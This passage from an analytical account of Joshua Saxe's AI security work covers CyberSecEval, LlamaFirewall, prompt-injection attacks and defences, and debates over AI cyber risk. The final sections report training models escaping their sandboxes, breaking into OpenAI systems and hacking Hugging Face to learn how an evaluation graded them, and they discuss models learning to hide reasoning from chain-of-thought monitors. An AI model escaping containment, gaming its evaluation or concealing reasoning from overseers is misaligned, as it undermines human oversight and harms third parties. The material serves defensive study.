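All these scores are now out of date. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a real vulnerability in a widely used open-source project that other automated tools had already tested heavily, according to the team's announcement, quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark from 2026, replaces puzzles with 898 real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, Google's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into a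 working attack. This is still hard, but the strongest models succeed in a significant share of cases.

### Did Llama 3 help attackers?

Meta released CyberSecEval 3 in July 2024 alongside the Llama 3.1 models, including the 405B version. CyberSecEval 3 added tests of what an attacker could gain from the models. In the phishing test, the tested model tried to persuade another LLM, playing a fictional victim, to take an action such as opening a malicious attachment. Four people rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues cautioned that a simulated victim only approximates a real person.

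The researchers also ran a trial with 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half experts in offensive security and half technical employees from other fields. Each volunteer spent an hour attacking a practice system with only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour attacking a different system of similar difficulty with help from Llama 3 405B. The researchers counted how many phases of the attack each person completed, from exploring the network to gaining higher privileges.

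With Llama, the non-experts completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less per phase, while the experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole attack in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent.

Novices' results varied so widely that the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit for them. The 22% is also hard to interpret because everyone worked without Llama first, so some of the gain may come from practice. Some sessions ran over into scheduled meetings, and some volunteers were reluctant to interrupt Llama's long answers, either of which could have hidden a benefit. Randomly assigning half the volunteers to use Llama in the first hour would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the model.

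Wan and colleagues also had Llama 3 attack a Windows server without human help in 85 runs. The model found open network services but failed every time it tried to exploit them. As in the exploit puzzles, the team used simple prompting and warned that a skilled attacker with a better setup might do more. For models offered through a cloud service, they recommended Llama Guard 3, a model that detects and blocks requests for help with attacks. This protects only the hosted service, since an attacker who downloads Llama can run it without Llama Guard.

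### Testing defensive work

The tests added in 2025 covered the kind of work Saxe had discussed in his essay on the AI-assisted SOC. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes two tests built with the security company CrowdStrike for CyberSecEval 4, a new version of the suite. Lauren Deason of Meta was the paper's contact, and Saxe was one of several core contributors.

For the malware test, the team ran malicious programs in an isolated Windows system and recorded what the programs did. An LLM wrote 609 questions about the records, and security experts checked and edited all of the questions. The models answered 23% to 34% correctly. The second test used published reports on attackers and their methods. Models that read the reports as images answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly, and they did 5 to 10 percentage points better when given the reports' text.

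Each question could have several correct options, and a model earned credit only if it chose all of them and nothing else. Because an answer with one small mistake scored the same as a completely wrong one, the scores understate how much the models understood, but they still allow a comparison between models. Deason and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length gained less on these questions than they do in mathematics and coding, and suggested that developers had not trained them for this kind of analysis. The scores are for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to those available now.

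### Prompt injection and LlamaFirewall

Meta's team also worked on protecting LLMs from attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an LLM reads so that it follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in their CV telling the model to recommend them. The attack works because an LLM receives its developer's instructions and the outside material as one continuous text.

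CyberSecEval 2 tested 15 injection techniques. In a simple case, the developer's instructions contain a secret key and tell the model not to reveal it. The user tells the model to forget those instructions, and a second LLM checks whether the reply contains the key. No model resisted reliably, though the 2024 paper gives inconsistent success rates for the attacks. Its abstract reports 26% to 41%, but the results section has an average as low as 17.1%. The conclusion gives 13% to 47%, which is the range the introduction reports for code interpreter abuse.

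In July 2024 Meta released Prompt Guard, a guardrail, meaning software that checks an LLM's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks unsafe. It caught 71.4% of injections hidden in outside material at a false positive rate of 1%. It also caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety rules, at a false positive rate of 3.9%. Saxe's earlier lesson about base rates applies here too, because if one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, a 3.9% rate means about 40 false alarms for every jailbreak caught. Wan and colleagues advised developers to retrain Prompt Guard on their own application's prompts before using it.

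LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in April 2025, extended this protection to agents, LLMs that take actions such as editing code or sending email. The system has three main parts, which the paper *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes as a final layer of defence. PromptGuard 2, a small, fast model, scans incoming text for known kinds of attack. AlignmentCheck uses an LLM to check the agent's reasoning for signs that it has stopped pursuing the user's goal. CodeShield checks the code the agent writes. Developers can also add their own rules. Chennabasappa told Help Net Security (*LlamaFirewall*) that the system works with any AI model, open or closed, whose developer allows extra security tools.

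The team tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while reading text that contains injections. Without protection, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that PromptGuard 2 alone reduced this to 7.5%, with little effect on the agents' ability to do their tasks. Adding AlignmentCheck reduced it to 1.75%. AlignmentCheck, which Meta called experimental, needs another LLM to read the agent's reasoning. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases.

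Later research gives reasons to doubt that 1.75% would hold against a determined attacker. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, blocked all or nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and three other benchmarks with a simple filter between the agent and its tools. They took this mainly as evidence that the benchmarks were flawed, and found weak attacks, poor measures of success and programming errors in them. In the same month, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. According to Prasetya, in *Prompt Injection Defense*, all 12 failed, most against more than 90% of attacks, though their developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

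### Can prompt injection be controlled?

Saxe did not expect guardrails to stop every attack. In June 2025 he compared injection detectors to Yara rules and other tools that security teams rely on even though attackers can evade each one. He advised developers to design applications to remove the most serious risks, then add detectors and keep retraining them on new attacks. He thought that calling every bypass of a detector a "vulnerability" misunderstood what detectors are for. In a post that September, he argued that prompt injection could be controlled "without any technical miracles", rejecting the common assumption that the problem needs a breakthrough in machine learning.

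Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", holds guardrails to a higher standard. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that slips commands into a database query. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the query and the user's data separately. A defence that worked 99% of the time would leave databases unsafe, and in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* he calls 95% "very much a failing grade" for web security. LLMs have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. According to a passage Willison (2025) shared on his blog, the problem may be unsolvable in today's models because an attacker can imitate any marker meant to identify trusted text.

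Both men want the application's design to limit what a successful injection can do, but they differ over how much a detector adds. Saxe's comparison works well for common attacks that many people reuse, because a team can collect examples and retrain on them. It applies less well when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.75% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 40 attempts. Anthropic's figures for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, show a similar pattern, according to manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem*. When the model was operating a computer with all safeguards on, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with one attempt and 50% with unlimited attempts. In coding environments, none succeeded.

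In autumn 2025, Meta adopted a design rule called the "Agents Rule of Two". As Willison quotes it, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted material, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. For instance, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can access private files could not send messages. The rule applies until researchers can detect injections reliably, so it supports Saxe's claim that developers can limit the damage without a breakthrough. But it restricts what agents can do, and many useful tasks need all three abilities. Willison (2026) goes further and agrees with another researcher that the only safe way to run an agent exposed to attackers is in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords or keys.

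### The team and its tools after Saxe

Saxe left Meta in February 2026, shortly after a promotion. He credits much of the work to his colleagues, and their papers' author lists support this. Bhatt is the first author of the first two CyberSecEval papers, Wan of the third, Chennabasappa of the LlamaFirewall paper, and Deason of the CyberSOCEval paper. Saxe is the last author of all five, a position that often goes to a project's senior researcher, and the contact for the three CyberSecEval papers.

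The team had begun to disperse before he left. Nikolaidis, who worked on CyberSecEval, Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall, moved to Meta's Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and later worked on monitoring for the launch of its Muse Spark model in April 2026. People outside Meta can still use the tools. In June 2026, Vaughan explained how to connect LlamaFirewall to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the UK AI Security Institute offers CyberSecEval 3 in a public library of AI tests.

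Saxe has become less confident in laboratory tests of this kind. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*, he argues that the methods that made malware classifiers trustworthy do not transfer to an agent that spends an hour on one investigation. Developers could use a fixed set of test files to check whether a change had improved a classifier, but he wants them to measure agents' performance in real use.

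## A new company and public arguments about AI risk, 2025 to 2026

Saxe left Meta by choice to start a company. He published his account of Meta on May 20, 2026, the day it laid off a tenth of its employees. He writes that he had just secured a position helping to lead its AI security work when he left, and that he gave up the money that would have come with the job. He admired Meta's engineers and their enthusiasm for ideas, but thought individual ambition had taken the place of a shared purpose. He writes that data scientists measured everyone's work, and that people put effort into bad metrics to look good in performance reviews.

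He founded Abundant Security with Hyrum Anderson and Gabe Gottlieb. The investor Cowboy Ventures lists the company on its job board as based in Las Vegas and describes its product as a platform for "exposure remediation". An exposure is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as an unpatched program or an administrator's login page open to the internet. The company's AI agents look for exposures, check which ones are real, assign each to someone and push for a fix.

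Stackforce's profile, from about May 2026, instead lists Saxe as chief technology officer and co-founder of "Security superintelligence labs", also from February 2026. The shared start date suggests that this was an earlier or provisional name for the same company, though it is unclear whether the name formally changed. In an interview later in 2026, Saxe used the name Abundant Security and a matching email address.

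### Do new exploits cause attacks?

In April 2026 security specialists were arguing about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Many predicted that attacks would grow as rapidly as the number of AI-discovered flaws. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe answered that people had made similar predictions before. They had expected fluent chatbots to cause a flood of social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into computers. They had also expected convincing AI voices to cause a flood of phone scams, and deepfakes a flood of misinformation. Some of this happened, but far less than predicted, even though the tools were almost free and needed no special skill. Turning a newly found flaw into an attack on a real target takes much more skill and infrastructure, so Saxe expected attackers to adopt AI bug-finding even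 more slowly.

Saxe argued that attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want. Simple phishing, stolen passwords and publicly known flaws still work for most of them, so a shortage of new exploits isn't holding them back. He wanted analysts to ask which groups the shortage does hold back, and how much more they would do without it.

Saxe also mocked alarmed commentators whose real message was "this is why you should buy our product", though he had a product of his own by then. The claim that most attackers rely on ordinary, known weaknesses is convenient for a company that fixes them, but that doesn't make the claim wrong.

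A reader replied that the flood had arrived. Fraud losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or about 38% a year. This rise seriously challenges Saxe's statement in a later post that "the sky has not fallen", but the figures don't separate AI from other causes and include some years before good chatbots were widely available. The reader also doubted that organisational friction slows attackers as much as it slows defenders.

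Saxe was less reassuring when he spoke to the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk later in 2026. He estimated that cybercrime causes $500 billion to $1 trillion in damage a year and has grown roughly 10% a year. He thought AI had added little to the total so far, but he didn't take much comfort from that. Criminal gangs are businesses, he said, and there is no reason to expect a ransomware gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. Coding agents had made software engineers perhaps three times as productive and might do the same for people who break into networks. He suggested that policymakers imagine three equally likely futures: one with no change, one somewhat worse, and one in which attackers suddenly have "armies of agents".

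One suggestion in the interview was that weaker states and armed groups could gain the most from agents, because agents could replace people who would take years to train. Leading military programmes already have talented operators and may not be short of labour. Saxe recalled a Russian attack that cut power to a couple of hundred thousand Ukrainians for about four hours, until operators switched to manual control. He asked what would happen if an invading army did that in a hundred places at once. Cyberweapons had disappointed national militaries for twenty years, but he gave "substantial probability" to their having strategic effects in future.

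He had changed his view of the technology quickly. In August 2025 Saxe wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 marked the end of a period in which major releases brought big technical surprises, and the start of one with incremental gains and exponential adoption. In the interview he described a larger change than he had forecast in August. He said that anyone working from an eighteen-month-old picture of AI and cyberwar would get policy completely wrong, because models had gone from "basically a joke" to superhuman at finding bugs.

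### Attackers or defenders?

On March 20, 2026, Saxe argued in a post that dual-use AI security tools gave attackers the advantage. He said the most effective AI tools were those that found vulnerabilities, which helps both attackers and defenders, while tools made for defence lagged behind.

By summer he was emphasising the defenders' advantages instead. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, a post of July 1, Saxe (2026) wrote that defenders outnumber attackers and have far more computing power, and that they control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. He also thought defenders had more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes, whereas defenders are losing and so have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

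He told ChinaTalk that AI had so far been more useful for defence than for offence. His main example was a Google team that had found and fixed thousands of bugs, which he thought were in the Chrome browser, apparently before attackers could use them. He also expected AI to help investigate the alerts that network detectors raise, since even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people to do it, and tens of thousands of AI agents could investigate far more.

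These statements are only partly consistent with the March post. In March, Saxe saw vulnerability-finding tools as the reason attackers were gaining, but in the interview the same kind of tool was his best evidence that defenders were gaining. Distinguishing companies that write software from organisations that run it helps reconcile the two views. Google can search its own browser for bugs before a release, but a hospital running other companies' programs gains nothing until it installs the fix, and attackers can study the flaw in the meantime. The large-scale bug fixing of 2026 may also have changed Saxe's mind. He kept some of his earlier worry, saying that defenders would win under ideal conditions but that real adoption was slow and "high-friction".

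*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also separates the long run from the short run. It argues that human researchers find only a small sample of the flaws in a large program. If defenders fix 1% of the flaws, one that an attacker finds at random has a 99% chance of still working. If AI eventually lets defenders fix 95%, that chance falls to 5%. The essay still expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, because fixes reach users slowly.

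*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) makes a similar forecast. It adds that many systems cannot be patched at all, and that flaws seem easier to find and exploit than to find and fix. In March, the prominent security figures Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos had already warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*).

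The weakest step in Saxe's July argument is that defenders will adopt AI quickly because they are losing. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations that have spent little on security because they assumed nobody had much reason to attack them, and predicts that AI will bring them more attackers and more frequent attacks, and leave them less time to install fixes. Saxe made much the same point about regional hospitals, where security may be the job of two IT staff. A strong motive to adopt AI doesn't give such organisations the money or people to do it.

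Saxe proposes using AI to fix the neglected problems that let most attackers in. He lists exposed administration pages, logins that need only a password, old software with known flaws, accounts with too many privileges, networks without internal barriers, and broken activity logs. This is conventional security advice, and it also comes close to describing Abundant Security's market.

### Releasing powerful models

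Saxe applied the same reasoning to the release of new models. He told ChinaTalk that the US government had held back Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time because they had crossed a threshold in tests of cyber capability. He thought officials should instead have based the decision on how attackers and defenders were using existing models and how vulnerable critical infrastructure was. He argued that they would have found defenders fixing tens of thousands of flaws and attackers still relying mostly on social engineering and known bugs. He concluded that releasing the models sooner would have done more good than harm.

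Saxe thought officials had relied too heavily on capability tests, although his own team at Meta had built such tests in CyberSecEval. His view follows from his April argument, because a test of what a model can do doesn't measure whether attackers will choose to use it.

Saxe also argued that restrictions would not keep these capabilities from attackers. Open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones, he said, and attackers could remove the models' safety training and fine-tune them for hacking. He thought restricting closed models would mostly hurt defenders, because criminals already found those models less attractive when the companies running them watched for abuse. He favoured wide access, with monitoring and rapid response to misuse.

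A delay may still be useful if defenders get a new model first, since even a few months could let them fix many flaws before attackers have anything similar. AI companies were already selling and granting private access to models they considered too dangerous for ordinary users, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. Saxe's objection applies most strongly to the smaller organisations that these arrangements leave out.

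He also wanted American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he warned, much of the democratic world might rely on Chinese models, which would run commands on its servers under the indirect influence of the Chinese government. He admitted that better open models would also help attackers, and that no one would be able to see them using the models, but he judged the risk of dependence on China far greater. He did not estimate either risk. He also thought that stopping the spread of these capabilities would require more cooperation between the United States and China than they had managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change.

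### The attacks of 2026

In January 2026 Saxe wrote that companies were rapidly giving attackers more AI systems to target, but that attackers had not shown up yet. In July he still saw no sudden change.

In May, Google's Threat Intelligence Group had already confirmed the first known real attack to use a "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to defenders) that an AI system had found and turned into a working exploit. According to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, a criminal had used a leading model to find a way around two-factor authentication, the extra code or prompt that backs up a password. The case shows that some criminals will make the effort Saxe thought most would avoid, but one example doesn't contradict his claim about most attackers.

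In September Anthropic published a long account of how people had misused Claude. AI agents increasingly handled reconnaissance, break-ins and data theft while humans chose the targets and reviewed important results, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *On Anthropic's AI Misuse Report* (2026). Attackers also used Claude to steal passwords and search for vulnerabilities on a large scale. Claude is a closed model, but the threat of monitoring did not deter all of them. Anthropic did detect these cases, and such monitoring is part of what Saxe recommends, but the detected cases don't show how many others it missed.

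In July Saxe had cited earlier threat research from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He interpreted these as showing that AI mostly strengthened existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and social engineering. He also told ChinaTalk that an FBI report showed only a little extra damage from AI.

Anthropic's September account partly fits this picture. Phishing and password theft are old techniques, and people still set the goals, but the agents did more of the work than before. Saxe's April essay focused on whether attackers needed new exploits, but AI can also increase the number of attacks by making old techniques easier to repeat. He acknowledged this possibility in the interview, as the worst of his three futures. One criminal's exploit and one company's records of misuse are too little evidence to tell which of the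 three is coming.

### Security inside the AI laboratories

The ChinaTalk interview began with a different danger, AI agents that attack someone without being told to. While OpenAI was training a new model on tasks that take many hours, copies of it escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the company's internal systems. After two such cases, OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem. In a third, the models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that hundreds of agents took part, trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them.

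Saxe called the attack alarming because it was predictable. Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute had all had similar incidents within about a year. The newsletter Risky Bulletin reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model escaped during a test at Irregular, and that Meta attributed the escape to a "misconfiguration". Three Anthropic models got out during the same test. Saxe and the newsletter both described a general failure to watch what the models were doing.

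Saxe said he could not speak directly about events inside OpenAI, but he had started a team at Meta that ran similar experiments. He compared the security culture around training to that of a graduate student computer lab, with sixty-hour weeks and constant pressure to release the next model. The OpenAI models ran in a weak sandbox that let them download software packages from the internet, and nobody seemed to be monitoring them. He thought basic, well-known precautions would have stopped all these incidents.

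He did not expect that to remain true for long. Companies improve models by training more copies on longer and more realistic tasks, and realistic tasks require access to real tools. Each of these changes gives the models more opportunities to do harm, so precautions that are good enough now may fail within a year.

For the present, Saxe saw "an enormous research overhang", meaning safety research that AI companies have not put into practice. He described several layers of protection:

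- training the model not to do things like hack a company to pass a test
- monitoring its internal activity for signs of deception
- reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works
- checking the tools it uses
- confining it in a better sandbox

He didn't think the world needed a research effort on the scale of Los Alamos yet.

ChinaTalk printed two objections to this below the interview. One, written by Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable, is that companies could adopt ordinary security controls now but could not yet do the same with alignment, the work of giving a model reliably good aims. Research on deceptive models mostly shows when they deceive, and no one has turned it into a dependable way to prevent or detect deception in widely used systems. The distinction is fair, since Saxe pointed to a large literature on alignment but named no method from it that would reliably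 have kept the models from attacking.

The other objection, which appears without a byline, is that monitoring a model's chain of thought can accidentally teach the model to hide its real reasoning. The danger is greatest when developers punish the bad reasoning they find during training, because the model can then score well by writing innocent-looking text. Developers can reduce the risk by monitoring the reasoning without training on what they see, so the risk is more a reason to monitor carefully than to avoid monitoring.

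The incidents also bear on Saxe's wider criticism of AI safety. In *Against technocentrism in AI safety*, posted on May 12, 2026, he objected that much of the field treats the model itself as the main source of risk. His account of the Hugging Face attack gives more weight to the model's surroundings, including deadlines, weak sandboxes and absent monitors. Kapoor and Narayanan report that the AI safety community has largely seen the incidents as a crisis of alignment. The two look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity view. Saxe is closer to the cybersecurity side, though he told ChinaTalk that better security alone would not be enough and that models also need good values.

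### A pause, regulation and an observatory

In October 2025, Saxe wrote a post on what practical AI security people should make of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would lead to human extinction. Saxe summarised their policy as halting AI development or regulating it heavily.

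Saxe told ChinaTalk that in a "utopian world" where all the American and Chinese labs could coordinate, he would perhaps pause AI development, do the safety research, put it into practice and continue. He didn't think this would happen. He expected market pressure to produce some safety, since nobody would buy a coding agent that attacked another company 0.1% of the time. But he thought companies would have no commercial reason to do more than their customers demanded, so "some kind of regulation" was probably necessary for the rest, though he did not say what it should require.

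His most concrete proposal is an observatory for AI and cyber risk. As far as he knew, no part of the US government, or of any friendly government, was tracking all the signs of how attackers use AI. The observatory would collect these signs, track how defenders use AI, and advise policymakers. Its staff would have to estimate much of this with statistical models based on indirect evidence, because nobody can directly count, for example, the ransomware gangs that use AI agents. Saxe compared its output to the maps of infection that governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic. He said that donors were ready to pay for it and that the difficulty was finding someone with experience in AI, security and forecasting to run it. ChinaTalk advertised the job with an eight-figure budget.

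The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, doubted that more reports would make hospitals improve their security before a disaster forced them to. Saxe replied that good data would still be useful in a crisis. As an example, he said an observatory could have improved the decision to delay the release of Mythos and GPT-5.6.

After a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Saxe wrote on Twitter that if runaway superintelligence, misalignment or mass unemployment became the major risks, institutions could deal with them "as they move over the horizon of actionability". ChinaTalk compared this to waiting to see whether the first nuclear test ignites the atmosphere before thinking about how to put out the fire, and asked how much time Saxe thought policymakers would have.

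Saxe's approach suits cybercrime, which does damage every year and leaves evidence that institutions can learn from. It works only if warnings arrive early enough and people act on them. An AI system that rapidly improved itself might give very little warning, and the people in charge might misjudge the warnings they did get. According to Saxe, OpenAI had two warnings before its models reached Hugging Face.
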